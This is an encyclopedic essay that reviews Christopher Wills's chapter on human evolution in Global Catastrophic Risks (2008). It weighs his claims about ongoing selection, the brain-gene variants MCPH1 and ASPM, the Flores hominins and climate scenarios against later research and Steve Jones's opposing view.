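# Christopher Wills on evolution and the future of humanity in Global Catastrophic Risks (2008)

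## The debate over human evolution before the chapter, and the book it was written for

*Evolution theory and the future of humanity* is a chapter by the biologist Christopher Wills in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection on large-scale dangers that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. Wills argues that humans evolved quickly in the recent past and are still evolving. He expects environmental upheavals to strengthen natural selection before long, and he asks how climate change, population change, genetic engineering and the settlement of other planets might affect the species.

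### What makes a population evolve

Geneticists use "evolution" to mean any change in the make-up of a population's gene pool, which is all the copies of all the genes its members carry. Many genes come in more than one version, called alleles. When an allele becomes more common or less common from one generation to the next, the population has evolved, even if the change isn't visible. Wills lists five causes of such change.

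The first is mutation, an error in copying DNA that supplies new alleles. In one gene that affects skin colour, a change of a single DNA letter from G to A replaces one building block of the resulting protein, which accounts for about a third of the difference in pigmentation between Europeans and Africans.

Natural selection then changes how common alleles are, because carriers of some alleles leave more surviving offspring than others. Most of the world's adults digest milk badly, but the ability to drink it spread among peoples who kept dairy cattle. The geneticist Steve Jones, whose view of human evolution today Wills opposed, gives this example in *Is Human Evolution Over?* (2015) and puts the share of people with this ability at about 90 per cent in Scotland and 40 per cent in southern Spain.

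Wills treats the other three causes as important but usually subordinate. Recombination shuffles existing alleles when the body makes eggs and sperm, so a chromosome a woman passes on may carry an allele from her mother next to one from her father. Genetic drift is change by chance. Jones pictures a bottle holding equal numbers of blue and green beads. If ten are poured out, seven may happen to be blue, and a population that grows back from those ten will be 70 per cent blue. Something similar happened on the Pacific island of Pingelap, where an eighteenth-century typhoon left very few survivors. One carried a rare allele for severe colour blindness, and the condition is now unusually common there. Gene flow is the movement of alleles between populations when their members have children together, as when African and European ancestries combined in African Americans.

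Selection can alter a population only if the trait in question is partly inherited, and heritability measures how far it is. Broad heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that comes from genetic differences of every kind. Narrow heritability, written h², counts only the additive effects of genes, the ones that parents pass on dependably, and it is the figure that predicts the response to selection:

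R = h² × S

Here S is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population, and R is the resulting shift in the next generation. If a farmer breeds only from sheep that average 10 kilograms heavier than the flock, and the narrow heritability of weight is 0.3, the grown lambs should average about 3 kilograms heavier than the old flock. A heritability figure holds for one population in one set of conditions. If every sheep ate an identical diet, food would explain less of the variation in weight, and heritability would rise even though no gene had changed.

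### Jones's case that evolution is over

Jones, of University College London, made his case in a 1991 New York Times article titled "Is evolution over?" and kept making it for more than twenty years. *Has Human Evolution Ended?*, a reply in Discover, summarizes his reasoning. Jones argued that natural selection once let only the fittest survive and reproduce, whereas almost everyone in the industrial West now grows up to have children. He also observed that life expectancy, after rising for a century, seemed to have reached a limit, and he took this as a sign that the species was running out of capacity to change. This second point is weak because better hygiene and food lengthened lives without any help from genes, so a plateau in their effects is not evidence about genetic potential. As the reply points out, breeders have produced some strains of mice that live nearly twice as long as normal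 and others that live half as long.

The argument from survival is much better, and Jones later gave figures for it. In 1601, by his figures, about 35 per cent of the children born in England and Wales lived to the age of 21, rising to 50 per cent in 1701, 58 per cent in 1801, 74 per cent in 1901 and 99 per cent in 2001. Selection can act on deaths before adulthood and on differences in the number of children people have, and Jones thinks these differences have shrunk too. Some powerful men once fathered hundreds of children while other men had none, but now, he says, nearly everyone in western Europe has about two.

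Geneticists combine both kinds of difference in a measure called the opportunity for selection, the variance in the number of surviving offspring divided by the square of the mean. If half a population has four children each and the other half has none, the mean is two, the variance is four and the measure equals 1. If everyone has two, it equals 0 and selection cannot act. Jones reports that the figure for The Gambia halved within 25 to 30 years, and that the figure for middle-class Indians is about a tenth of that for India's hill tribes. Times Higher Education reported that he told the Royal Society evolution had lost 94 per cent of its force.

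However, this measure gives only the maximum possible selection, which would occur if every difference in family size were inherited. Actual selection may be far lower, or may hold steady while the maximum falls. An average of two children is also compatible with either of the populations just described.

Jones's next argument concerns mutation. A woman's eggs form before she is born, so only a few cell divisions separate the egg that made her from the eggs she passes on. Men make sperm all their lives, and each cell division can introduce an error. Jones told The Times of London that older fathers are the main source of new mutations, a claim Cornwell (2009) soon pressed him on in *Steve Jones*. UPI (2008) reported his figures as around 300 divisions for a father of 29 and well over a thousand for a father of 50. The numbers he gave vary (he told Cornwell 2,000 for the 50-year-old, and in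 2015 said at most 1,000 for a man of 60), but the trend is clear enough. Older fathers are more likely to have children with certain conditions caused by new mutations, including one common form of dwarfism.

It is less clear that older fathers have become scarcer. Jones claims that men in rich countries now start having children late, have few and stop early, so that fewer of them become fathers after 40. When Cornwell objected that United Nations figures appeared to contradict this, Jones brushed the objection aside. His 2015 lecture compares France with Pakistan and Cameroon, where fathers over 40 are more common, but this is at best a substitute for comparing France with its own past. A modest fall in the mutation rate would also still leave enough new mutations for evolution to act on. According to the reply in Discover, every child has at least two new mutations with a detectable effect,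 which came to ten billion or more per generation in a world of five billion people.

Finally, Jones argues that populations are mixing. Drift is powerful where groups are small and isolated, and travel has ended the isolation. He calls the bicycle the most important invention of all to an evolutionary biologist. His parents were born three miles apart in west Wales, he and his wife about 3,000. His explanation of why drift has weakened is hard to fault, but gene flow is itself one of the five causes of change, and allele frequencies move when long-separated populations mix. Large populations also make selection more efficient. In an isolated village of fifty people, luck can easily outweigh the advantage of an allele that raises the number of children by 1 per cent, but among millions it matters little once the allele has got past its first few carriers.

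Jones has usually qualified the conclusion more carefully than the headlines have. The abstract of his *Is Human Evolution Over?* (2009), a lecture at Darwin College, Cambridge, says that adaptive evolution is more or less over "for the time being, and at least in the developed world". He conceded to Cornwell that genes for resistance to HIV might spread, but said this would not significantly change the species. By the geneticists' definition, it would plainly be evolution. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the word covers any shift in allele frequencies or only changes large enough to remake the species. The anthropologist John Hawks, whose work on recent selection Wills cites, had no patience with Jones's qualifications. In *Human evolution stopping?*, he answers his own question with "Wrong, wrong, wrong."

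### Wills before 2008

Wills, by contrast, came to the question through research on why populations hold so much genetic variation. He took his doctorate in genetics at Berkeley in 1965 and joined the University of California, San Diego, in 1972. Wills's speaker biography for the *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, held by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, lists among his interests the maintenance of variation in human populations, rainforests and coral reefs.

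Selection for the best allele ought to eliminate the rest, so the survival of several alleles needs explaining. One explanation is balancing selection, which keeps them in a population together. The standard example is the sickle-cell allele. Two copies cause a serious blood disease, but one copy helps its carrier resist malaria, so where malaria is common the allele neither takes over nor disappears. Wills gives more weight to frequency-dependent selection, in which an allele's advantage changes with how common it is. He is interested in the form that favours rare alleles. Each one spreads while it is scarce and loses its advantage as it becomes common, until the population settles into a mixture. Maintaining the mixture reduces the population's fitness less as the alleles approach that balance, so a population can maintain many such mixtures at once. A species with this variation can adapt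 to new conditions without waiting for new mutations, which somewhat weakens Jones's point about fathers.

In *The Runaway Brain* (1993) Wills applied evolutionary genetics to the growth of the human brain, which he explained by a feedback loop between brains, bodies, genes and culture. The reply in Discover gives a hypothetical example of such a loop, in which a new hunting technique 50,000 years ago lets more tribes live in one area. People meet more often, and their language grows more complicated as a result. Anyone whose genes make them slightly better at understanding speech gains mates and allies and leaves more children. Some of those children make society and language more complicated still, and the cycle repeats. Campbell's 2003 review, also titled *The Runaway Brain*, compares the process to the one that produced the peacock's tail, in which a female preference and a male ornament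 reinforced each other. The Kirkus Reviews notice of the book also mentions the body's role in the loop: because the human birth canal is narrow, babies are born immature, and their brains do much of their growing among other people.

The loop needs inherited differences in mental ability for selection to act on. As evidence of these differences, the Discover article relies on Thomas Bouchard's study of 56 pairs of identical twins raised apart, which attributed between 40 and 70 per cent of the variation in the traits tested to genes. This is reasonable evidence that such differences exist today, but it cannot show that the loop ran as described in the past, still less that it is running now. The same article acknowledges that the recent rush of technology has had no measurable physical effect on the brain because there has been too little time.

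*Children of Prometheus* (1998) made the bolder claim that human evolution is speeding up. In his review, the biologist Paul Gross writes that Wills rejects the usual separation of biological from cultural evolution. By Gross's account, Wills argues that people with greater mental capacity change their surroundings more, that the changed surroundings select for still more capacity, and that migration merges populations and increases variation. Jones and Wills therefore draw opposite conclusions from the mixing of peoples. Jones thinks it stops drift, while Wills thinks it gives selection more variation to act on.

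The book's best evidence comes from cases such as Tibet. The Kirkus Reviews notice of *Children of Prometheus* highlights the finding that Tibetan babies at high altitude get more oxygen in the womb, and more often reach a normal birth weight, than the babies of Chinese settlers in the same area. This is good evidence that people have adapted since reaching the plateau. But it does little to refute Jones, who accepts that humans evolved in the recent past but denies that people in rich countries are still evolving. Thomas Sambrook, a psychologist at the University of Stirling, identified this gap in Times Higher Education's *Why change has not taken a rest* (2000). He argued that contraception has made having children a matter of choice, and that a book claiming evolution is accelerating "really ought to have discussed human reproduction because that is where selection occurs." Gross admired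 the book but was unconvinced by Wills's dismissal of the idea that inherited differences in intelligence explain social differences, because Wills's whole argument rests on the biology of mental ability.

Wills briefly discusses reproduction in the 2008 chapter. He cites Jones's 1991 article for the view he opposes, and replies that the apparent lull in selection is at most a "rare halcyon period" and may be largely an illusion.

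### The book

*Global Catastrophic Risks* appeared in July 2008 with contributions from 25 experts. Bostrom and Cirkovic wanted an introduction for educated readers from any discipline and hoped it would stimulate research and public discussion. They admit that the subjects look ill-assorted but give several reasons for treating them together. Some hazards share a mechanism, since a large asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war would all fill the atmosphere with soot or fine particles and disturb the climate. People make the same errors of judgement about different risks, and a society with limited money and attention has to compare dangers before deciding which to tackle first.

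The editors define a global catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did 10 billion dollars' worth of damage would not qualify. An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars would, even if some region escaped unharmed. They deliberately leave the boundary between these points vague. They rate severity by scope (how many people a disaster affects), intensity (how badly) and probability. The worst class is existential risks, which threaten to extinguish Earth-originating intelligent life or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically. The distinction matters for a chapter on evolution because a catastrophe that kills most people, but not all, leaves a population that can go on evolving.

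The volume has four parts: "Background", risks from nature, risks from unintended consequences, and risks from hostile acts. The editors call this division of risks a convenience, since the harm an earthquake does depends so heavily on where and how people build. Part I supplies general context and guidance on method. It opens with the physicist Fred Adams on the long-term fate of the Earth and the universe. Wills's chapter is second, followed by the sociologist James Hughes on apocalyptic habits of thought and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, on the biases that distort judgements of risk.

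Wills therefore had no single hazard to assess. He asks how the disasters discussed in the rest of the volume might affect future human evolution, and treats them as events that might make natural selection strong again.

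## The chapter's argument that natural selection still acts on humans

Wills follows Darwin in holding that natural selection operates in every generation, even in a stable environment. New mutations keep arising, and a few let their carriers make better use of the same surroundings. Selection is slow in these conditions because it mostly fine-tunes a population that already fits its environment. Environmental change speeds it up, and Wills counts culture as part of the human environment.

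Wills uses the idea of a "halcyon period" to explain why selection might seem to have stopped. Since agriculture began about 10,000 years ago, the population has grown enormously, and many people who would once have died young have lived to have children. Wills suspects that this lull in selection is largely an illusion, because psychological pressures and new environmental factors (he cites a paper on male infertility) now help determine who reproduces. If the lull is real, he expects it to end soon, when environmental upheaval makes selection strong again.

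But a disaster strengthens selection only if survival depends partly on genes. Suppose one person in ten carries an allele that protects against a new disease, and an epidemic kills a tenth of the carriers and half of everyone else. Carriers then rise from 10 to about 17 per cent of the population in a single outbreak. A flood that drowns half the population regardless of genotype would leave carriers at 10 per cent, apart from chance variation.

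A 10,000-year lull in selection almost certainly never happened. By Jones's own figures, more than four in ten English and Welsh children still died before the age of 21 in 1801. Farming also made some kinds of selection stronger. In *Clues to Our Past*, a summary of an early search of the genome for recent selection, Liza Gross (2006) notes that farming brought crowding and new infections, and that resistance to malaria and the ability to digest milk in adulthood show strong signs of selection. But Jones was talking about the last few generations in rich countries, which this evidence doesn't cover.

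The chapter conflates three claims: that humans evolved quickly in the recent past, that they can still evolve, and that selection is changing them now. Nobody in this debate seriously disputes the second, which requires only inherited variation. Most of the chapter's genetic evidence concerns the past, and the argument is weakest where Wills takes that evidence as a sign that "natural selection is continuing to act powerfully on our species".

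### The microcephalin and ASPM variants

Human brains have more than three times the volume of chimpanzee brains, and most of that growth happened in the last 2.5 million years. Wills reports that genes active in the brain changed more in the human lineage than in other primates, both in how strongly the body uses them and in the proteins they make. These comparisons span millions of years, so for recent evolution he turns to two genes, microcephalin (MCPH1) and ASPM. Mutations that disable either gene cause microcephaly, an abnormally small brain. Adults with the MCPH1 form have brains of about 400 cubic centimetres, compared with a normal range of 1,200 to 1,600.

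Evans, Gilbert and colleagues (2005), in *Microcephalin, a Gene Regulating Brain Size, Continues to Evolve Adaptively in Humans*, studied a common variant of MCPH1 that causes no disease. They read about 23,000 DNA letters of the gene in 89 people from around the world. Everyone has two copies of the gene, so this gave 178 sequences, which fell into 86 versions. One version made up 33 per cent of the sequences, while no other exceeded about 6 per cent, and 18 people had two copies of it. The researchers then simulated the gene's history five million times without selection, and no run produced that many people with two copies. They also simulated steady populations, rapid growth, repeated bottlenecks and up to five separate groups, and chance remained a very poor explanation.

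They dated the variant by counting mutations. The 94 copies of the common version and its close relatives had accumulated 93 mutations since their common ancestor, or about one per copy. Humans and chimpanzees differ at 1.36 per cent of the letters in this stretch after some six million years apart. At that rate, a copy picks up one mutation in roughly 37,000 years, so the common ancestor lived about that long ago, with a wide 95 per cent range of 14,000 to 60,000 years.

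The same laboratory published a companion study of the other gene, ASPM, titled *Ongoing adaptive evolution of ASPM, a brain size determinant in Homo sapiens* (Mekel-Bobrov, Gilbert and colleagues, 2005). The team found 106 versions of the gene in 90 people. One had a frequency of 21 per cent, and no other exceeded 3.3 per cent. They estimated that the common version arose only about 5,800 years ago, with a range of 500 to 14,100 years. Wills concluded that it must give its carriers an advantage of several per cent.

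The size of the advantage follows from simple arithmetic. Let the allele begin as one copy among the 20,000 carried by a population of 10,000 people, and let it reach 40 per cent, roughly its frequency in Europeans. At 25 years to a generation, 5,800 years is 232 generations. If each copy multiplies a person's expected number of surviving children by 1 + s, the odds of the allele, p/(1 − p), grow by the same factor every generation:

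(1 + s)²³² = (0.40 / 0.60) ÷ (1 / 19,999) ≈ 13,300

This gives s ≈ 0.042, an advantage of about 4 per cent per generation, provided that the date is right and selection is the cause. The estimate depends heavily on the date: the advantage would have to be an absurd 61 per cent if the allele is 500 years old, but only 1.7 per cent if it is 14,100 years old and about 0.25 per cent if it is 100,000 years old.

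We would learn little about present selection from even a correct date. Only about eight of the 232 generations have lived since 1800. If selection had stopped completely that year, the allele would still have reached about 32 per cent, and we could not detect the difference with a date accurate only to within several thousand years.

In any case, the date is probably wrong. Yu, Hill and colleagues (2007), in *Comment on "Ongoing Adaptive Evolution of ASPM, a Brain Size Determinant in Homo sapiens"*, compared the gene with real DNA from elsewhere in the genome rather than with simulations, which may misrepresent human history, and found ASPM unremarkable. One test measured how far the DNA on either side of the allele stayed identical among carriers. Recombination breaks up these shared blocks over time, so a long block around a common allele suggests that the allele spread quickly. On this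 test, 90 per cent of the comparison regions showed at least as strong a signal of selection as ASPM. An allele that had risen within 6,000 years should sit in a block extending hundreds of thousands of DNA letters in either direction, but the block around this allele broke down within about 100,000. Yu and colleagues concluded that the allele was at least tens of thousands of years old, and possibly more than 100,000.

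The allele's geographic distribution is also hard to reconcile with an origin 5,800 years ago. Wills describes the allele as found chiefly in Europe and the Middle East, but the map in his chapter shows it at 59 per cent in a sample of 16 Papuans. Yu and colleagues point out that the ancestors of the New Guinea highlanders are thought to have separated from those of Europeans about 40,000 years ago. Wills cites other papers from 2007 but not theirs. Two of Yu's colleagues, Eric Wang and Robert Moyzis, also worked on the genome survey that Wills cites as evidence of rapid evolution, so the group was hardly hostile to the idea of recent selection.

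The evidence for selection on MCPH1 has weakened too. When a population expands into new territory, an allele that happens to be common among the pioneers can become common across a region without being useful. According to the review *Autosomal recessive primary microcephaly (MCPH)*, models of human history that combine population growth with geographical structure could produce the patterns at both genes. In *Tone and genes*, Dediu (2021) judges that the signal of selection at both genes is probably an artefact.

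No one has found that the variants affect brain size or intelligence, either. A mutation that breaks a gene can shrink the brain even if the common working versions of the gene all work equally well, so there was never a strong reason to suppose that the variants had such effects. Science News, in *Evolving genes may not size up brain*, reported brain scans of 120 adults that showed no link between either variant and brain volume. Mekel-Bobrov, Posthuma and colleagues (2007), in *The ongoing adaptive evolution of ASPM and Microcephalin*, found that higher intelligence did not explain the spread of the variants. Wills does cite this study, which was by members of the original team. Rushton, Vernon and Bons (2007), in *No evidence that polymorphisms of brain regulator genes Microcephalin and ASPM*, tested 644 Canadian adults and found that neither variant was linked to mental ability, head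 size or altruism. Rushton was notorious for his claims about race and intelligence, so he had no obvious reason to want that result.

Wills replies that detailed studies may yet reveal small differences, and that selection can work on small differences as well as large ones. This is partly fair, because Rushton and colleagues could reliably have detected an effect that explained 2 per cent of the variation in mental ability, whereas single genes typically explain about 0.1 per cent. But such a small effect could not easily produce a large advantage. If the ASPM variant explained 0.1 per cent of the variation in IQ, each copy would raise IQ by about 0.7 of a point. For this to produce a 4 per cent advantage, people 15 points above average would need almost 90 per cent more surviving children than the average person, which is very hard to believe.

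The ASPM variant may affect how people perceive tones in speech. Dediu describes an experiment with 426 Cantonese speakers that linked the variant to this ability, but not to musical pitch, rhythm or working memory. Even if the effect is real, it does not show that selection favoured the variant.

### How common were rapid sweeps?

Wills also cites Hawks and four colleagues (2007), who searched the whole genome for long shared blocks and found signs of strong recent selection in more than 2,000 regions. By their calculation, humans evolved 100 times as fast over the last 40,000 years as they had before. They attribute this partly to population growth, because more people produce more new mutations, including helpful ones.

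Wills noticed that such a rate raises a problem. If alleles at 2,000 places each gave a 1 per cent advantage and their effects multiplied, having the better allele at 100 more of these places would multiply a person's expected number of surviving children by 2.7. Differences on this scale would put everyone with the worse alleles at a severe disadvantage. Wills suggests that frequency-dependent selection may maintain many of the new alleles while causing less disadvantage.

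There may also have been far fewer sweeps, or rapid rises of a favoured allele. In *Localizing Recent Adaptive Evolution in the Human Genome*, Williamson, Hubisz and colleagues (2007) examined 1.2 million variable sites in African-American, European-American and Chinese samples, using a method designed to allow for population history. They found 101 regions near known genes with very strong evidence of a recent sweep. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because this study set a strict threshold, but a twentyfold gap shows how much the count depends on the method. Reported sweeps can also turn out to be mistaken. Researchers once believed that FOXP2, a gene involved in speech, had undergone a recent sweep, until a study of hundreds of genomes from around the world traced the signal to the choice of people in the original sample.

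Hernandez, Kelley and colleagues (2011) went further in *Classic Selective Sweeps Were Rare in Recent Human Evolution*. An allele that sweeps through a population carries neighbouring DNA with it, which reduces variation nearby. If sweeps had often driven changes in proteins, variation should be lower around those changes than around mutations that leave proteins unaltered, but the team found no such difference in 179 genomes. Enard, Messer and Petrov (2014) replied in *Genome-wide Signals of Positive Selection in Human Evolution* that harmful mutations also reduce variation and had masked the difference. After correcting for this, they found frequent adaptation. The 100-fold figure is therefore best read as a contested estimate. Even if sweeps were rare, evolution was not necessarily slow, because selection can also change a trait through small shifts in the frequency of many alleles that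 were already common. Such shifts leave little of the evidence that Hawks and his colleagues looked for.

Mixing between populations can also speed up selection, although Wills's chapter treats it mainly as keeping human groups from diverging. A new mutation is rare for most of the time it takes to spread. With the 4 per cent advantage worked out above, an allele needs about 187 generations to go from one copy to 10 per cent, and only 44 more to reach 40 per cent. *Admixture-enabled selection for rapid adaptive evolution in the Americas* (2020) describes how mixing lets an allele skip the slow early stage, because it can already be fairly common when it enters the combined population.

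### Disease and social rank

Wills argues that humans are "without a doubt" still evolving. His best reason is that infectious diseases, including tuberculosis, AIDS, malaria, influenza and diarrhoeal diseases, still kill huge numbers of people. The organisms that cause them also keep evolving, so resistance that works today may fail later. Malaria meets every requirement for selection because it kills many children before they can reproduce and some differences in resistance are inherited, as the sickle-cell allele shows.

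This is enough to refute the claim that selection has ended for the species. It is much weaker against Jones's narrower claim about rich countries, where few people die of infections before having children. Selection also doesn't always produce change. Where malaria is constant and the sickle-cell allele has reached equilibrium, selection acts on every generation of children, but the allele's frequency stays roughly the same. Wills gives no figures for alleles whose frequencies disease is changing now.

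Wills's argument about work is weaker. He cites research by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot and his colleagues showing that people at the top of a workplace hierarchy are healthier than those at the bottom, and even than those just below the top. Wills treats this as a psychological pressure that must play some part in selection. That would require low rank to reduce the number of surviving children people have, and the traits that lead to low rank, or that make people vulnerable to its effects, to be partly heritable. Much of the illness associated with rank appears in middle age, after most people have finished having children. If a clerk with three grown children dies of a heart attack at 58, his death has no evolutionary effect unless it harms the children's own chances of reproducing. Wills offers no evidence on family size by rank, so his example shows a difference in health but not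 whether that difference affects evolution.

### Selection for intellectual diversity

Wills suggests that selection favours a variety of minds. He regards IQ as only one aspect of intelligence, and cites the psychologists Daniel Goleman, who stresses social ability, and Howard Gardner, who proposes multiple intelligences ranging from the musical to the mechanical. Everyone has a different mix of these abilities. If genes contribute to them, and each ability is most advantageous when few people have it, selection will keep many alleles in circulation. For example, musical ability may benefit a village's only musician more than it would benefit one of forty.

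Suppose, as a made-up example, that a variant's advantage is 0.1 × (0.3 − p), where p is its frequency. At 5 per cent, its carriers have an advantage of 2.5 per cent, so it spreads, though only to about 5.1 per cent in the next generation. At 50 per cent, carriers have a disadvantage of 2 per cent, and the variant declines. It therefore settles at 30 per cent, where neither type has an advantage and keeping both does the population no harm. The sickle-cell balance, by contrast, does permanent harm, because some children in every generation inherit two copies and fall ill.

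Wills's real example comes from fruit flies. Larvae with the "rover" allele of a gene called *for* move about while feeding, whereas those with two copies of the "sitter" allele stay put. Rovers do better when food is scarce because they find more of it, and sitters do better when it is plentiful because they waste no effort. In Wills's account, though, the advantage depends on the food supply, not on how common each type is. The title of the study he cites, *Evolution of foraging behavior in Drosophila by density-dependent selection*, also refers to density, meaning crowding, rather than frequency. Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2007) provided better evidence that frequency-dependent selection occurs, at least in flies. In *Maintaining a behaviour polymorphism by frequency-dependent selection on a single gene*, they reported that each type of larva did best when it was the rarer one, provided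 that food was short.

Wills suggests that MCPH1 may be a case of frequency-dependent selection in humans, since the common variant has not completely taken over in any population. The data he relies on don't support this. Evans and colleagues found the variant at a frequency of 100 per cent in five of their samples, including those from the Karitiana and Surui of Brazil. The samples contained only 10 to 21 people each, so these populations may contain a few copies of other variants, but the pattern gives no reason to think the variant loses its advantage as it becomes common. The researchers said their results could not distinguish frequency-dependent selection from other kinds.

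Two predictions follow from Wills's hypothesis. One is that genes influencing brain function should have more alleles in humans than in chimpanzees. He expected this to be hard to test, because most of the relevant differences probably lie in the DNA that controls when genes are active. Chimpanzees are also more genetically varied than humans overall, so a simple count of alleles would be misleading. The test would have to compare brain genes with other genes within each species.

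The other prediction is that balancing selection maintains these alleles, probably with a frequency-dependent component. Verweij and colleagues (2012) tested a similar idea for personality in *Maintenance of Genetic Variation in Human Personality*. Balancing selection keeps alleles common, so common alleles should explain most of the inherited variation. In genetic data from more than 8,000 people, they explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in personality, whereas genes account for around 30 per cent in twin and family studies. The researchers thought it more likely that much of the inherited variation came from mildly harmful mutations that selection had not yet removed. This evidence concerns personality rather than talent, so it counts against Wills only indirectly.

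Gardner's separate intelligences are also doubtful. When Rushton and colleagues analysed eleven tests of verbal and practical reasoning, every one correlated at 0.69 or higher with a single underlying factor, so people who did well on one test tended to do well on the rest. None of the tests measured musical or political skill, and Gardner could still be right about those. But the more abilities rise and fall together, the weaker the trade-off between talents that would let selection favour one kind of mind when another had become too common.

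## The chapter's long-run scenarios and their place in the book

Wills starts with what past disasters did to other species to judge what future ones might do to human evolution. His main example is the roughly ten-kilometre-wide asteroid that struck Mexico's Yucatán peninsula about 65 million years ago. By Wills's account, it released the energy of 100 million megatons of TNT, at least a million times that of the largest hydrogen bomb, and dust blocked out the sun over the following six months. All the dinosaurs died, and only a few mammals and birds survived.

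### How quickly life recovers

Wills estimates that the planet took "the better part of a million years" to become green again, and that another 4 million years passed before new mammals had filled the niches left by the great reptiles. Later discoveries suggest that recovery began much sooner in some places. Christopher Lowery and colleagues reported in 2018 that marine life returned to the impact crater within years and was thriving within 30,000 years. Tyler Lyson and colleagues found in 2019 that the number of mammal species in Colorado had doubled within about 100,000 years of the impact. Recovery was much slower by other measures, such as the diversity of some plankton, which took about 10 million years to recover.

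Life after a recovery also differs from what came before. The Permian–Triassic extinction, about 251 million years ago, eliminated more than 90 per cent of species. Therapsids, reptiles with some mammalian features, then dominated the land but later lost ground to the dinosaurs, whose earliest known fossils date from 20 million years after the disaster. Even a million years is about 40,000 human generations, so the survivors of a comparable disaster would have to live in the damaged world.

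Wills argues that evolution can also be fast enough to observe. Three species of *Tragopogon*, a flowering plant, reached Washington State from Europe about a century ago, and two new species soon arose from crosses between them. But these new species formed by chromosome doubling, and Wills notes that human babies with twice the normal number of chromosomes die soon after birth. The example is therefore little evidence of how quickly a new human species could form.

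Wills's evidence on ecological recovery comes from his own research. *Nonrandom Processes Maintain Diversity in Tropical Forests* (Wills and colleagues, 2006) used censuses of seven plots in Asia and the Americas, each covering 16 to 52 hectares. Field teams had identified every tree at least a centimetre thick and returned five or ten years later. The researchers divided the plots into small squares and estimated how many species to expect among ten trees that had died, ten that had newly reached a centimetre, and ten that had survived. The larger survivors were generally the most diverse group, because trees survived better where their species was rare. This could be because specialized pests spread more easily among crowded trees of one species, or because neighbours that need the same resources compete for them.

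A programming error spoiled one of the analyses. After it was corrected, the pattern broadly held in six plots, but in the Sri Lankan plot common species now died disproportionately often only in the smallest squares. *Nonrandom, diversifying processes are disproportionately strong in the smallest size classes* describes a longer test, which followed 7,977 trees of 186 species from 1971 to 2013. Survivors in the two smallest size classes belonged to up to 30 per cent more species than expected by chance, but larger survivors did not. Rarity is therefore probably an advantage, but it may mostly benefit young trees.

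Wills and colleagues expected a damaged forest to recover quickly only if the lost species survived elsewhere and could return, which a global extinction would rule out. In the chapter, Wills keeps part of this caution, predicting rapid recovery only "after limited damage".

Wills connected the forests to his ideas about the brain in a lecture at the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference in Oxford, where the book was launched. The programme listed him for the afternoon of 18 July 2008. According to the conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), he argued that the variety of minds he attributes to frequency-dependent selection lets the species collectively do far more than any individual, and that the same kind of selection may help diversity recover after a catastrophe. The next speaker, the economist Robin Hanson, considered a simpler kind of variety, in people's resistance to a disaster. If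 they differ greatly, a few may survive a disaster that kills almost everyone, so it may be worthwhile to increase the differences by building refuges. Hanson's argument is easier to defend because it doesn't require selection to have favoured different kinds of mind.

### The Flores hominins and the effects of isolation

Wills's most striking example of recent change in the human family is *Homo floresiensis*, hominins from the Indonesian island of Flores, nicknamed "hobbits". They stood about a metre tall and had brains no larger than a chimpanzee's. Wills suggests that their ancestors were larger, and that selection reduced their size after they reached islands where food was scarce. He calls them "expert tool users and hunters" and says they survived until 12,000 years ago.

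The date is wrong. *Early evolution of small body size in Homo floresiensis* (2024) dates the best-known skeleton to about 60,000 years ago, and the last stone tools that archaeologists attribute to the species are about 50,000 years old. The hunting is doubtful too. *Taphonomic analysis at Liang Bua reveals the behavioral and technological capabilities* (2026) examines tooth marks and other damage on the bones of dwarf elephant relatives from the cave where the hobbits were found. Komodo dragons had probably reached the carcasses first and left only the poorer parts for the hobbits to scavenge. The researchers also found no sign that the hobbits used fire. Wills's argument that new hunting opportunities must have driven the hobbits' skill at making weapons now has little support.

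Wills's claims about their size are better supported. *Le minuscule humérus d'un Homo floresiensis* (Christian, 2024) describes remains about 700,000 years old from hominins even smaller than the later hobbits. According to the 2024 study of body size, hominins reached Flores between 1 million and 1.27 million years ago, shrank within about 300,000 years and then stayed small. Their skulls and teeth strongly suggest that they descended from early *Homo erectus* from Java, the ancestor Wills considered most likely. Nobody yet knows how their brains became so small. Flores shows that isolation can transform a hominin's body, but the change may have taken as long as our own species has existed.

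Wills imagines a future disaster that might isolate people in this way. In his scenario, global warming melts all the world's glaciers and raises the sea by 80 metres, which floods farmland and leads to war. If society then broke down and lost its technology, human groups might separate and begin to diverge. Such a rise would take far longer than most of the disruption he describes. In their introduction to the book, Bostrom and Cirkovic quote projections of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of this century.

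Wills thinks lasting separation unlikely. In all but the most extreme cases, he expects technology and communication to return within a few generations, after which people from different groups would again have children together. Some standard population genetics supports him. If two alleles are equally common in an isolated group, genetic drift takes about 2.8N generations, on average, to eliminate one of them, where N is the number of people who breed. With 500 breeding adults, that is about 1,400 generations, or 35,000 years. Selection can act faster, but even an allele with the 4 per cent advantage discussed earlier needs thousands of years to become common. A little contact also slows divergence. As a rule of thumb, one migrant per generation stops drift from making two groups completely different genetically, whatever their size.

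### Disaster with and without time to adapt

The chapter ends with three scenarios. In one, drastic climate change happens so quickly that the few survivors have no time to adapt. Wills compares them with the Norse colonists of Greenland, who he says died out when the climate changed because they could not switch from eating meat to eating fish.

The Greenland Norse are a poor example of a failure to adapt. In 1999 Jette Arneborg and colleagues reported chemical evidence from Norse skeletons that seafood had risen from about 20 per cent of the diet among the early settlers to about 80 per cent near the end. Much of this seafood was probably seal. The colony also lasted for more than 400 years, and its trade with Europe declined as the climate cooled. The Norse may have changed their habits considerably and still failed, which is a more worrying lesson than the one Wills drew.

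In another scenario the environment changes over generations, which gives people time to alter their behaviour. Wills expects population control to have the largest immediate effect. He also expects people to grow crops in water under huge translucent domes and to eat more soy protein, whose production he says had grown by 400 per cent in thirty years. He doesn't think governments will do much until a series of catastrophes forces them to.

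Neither scenario fits well with Wills's earlier claim that environmental upheaval will make natural selection strong again. If a disaster happens too quickly, selection has little chance to produce new adaptations, and a group that dies out leaves no descendants. If people cope by changing their diets and farms, their genes matter less to who survives. Selection would be strongest between these extremes, in a long crisis where inherited differences affected who survived. Wills says little about that case. He acknowledges that the behavioural changes would not be evolutionary, "at least at first", but doesn't explain what would follow.

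### Would catastrophes produce a world government?

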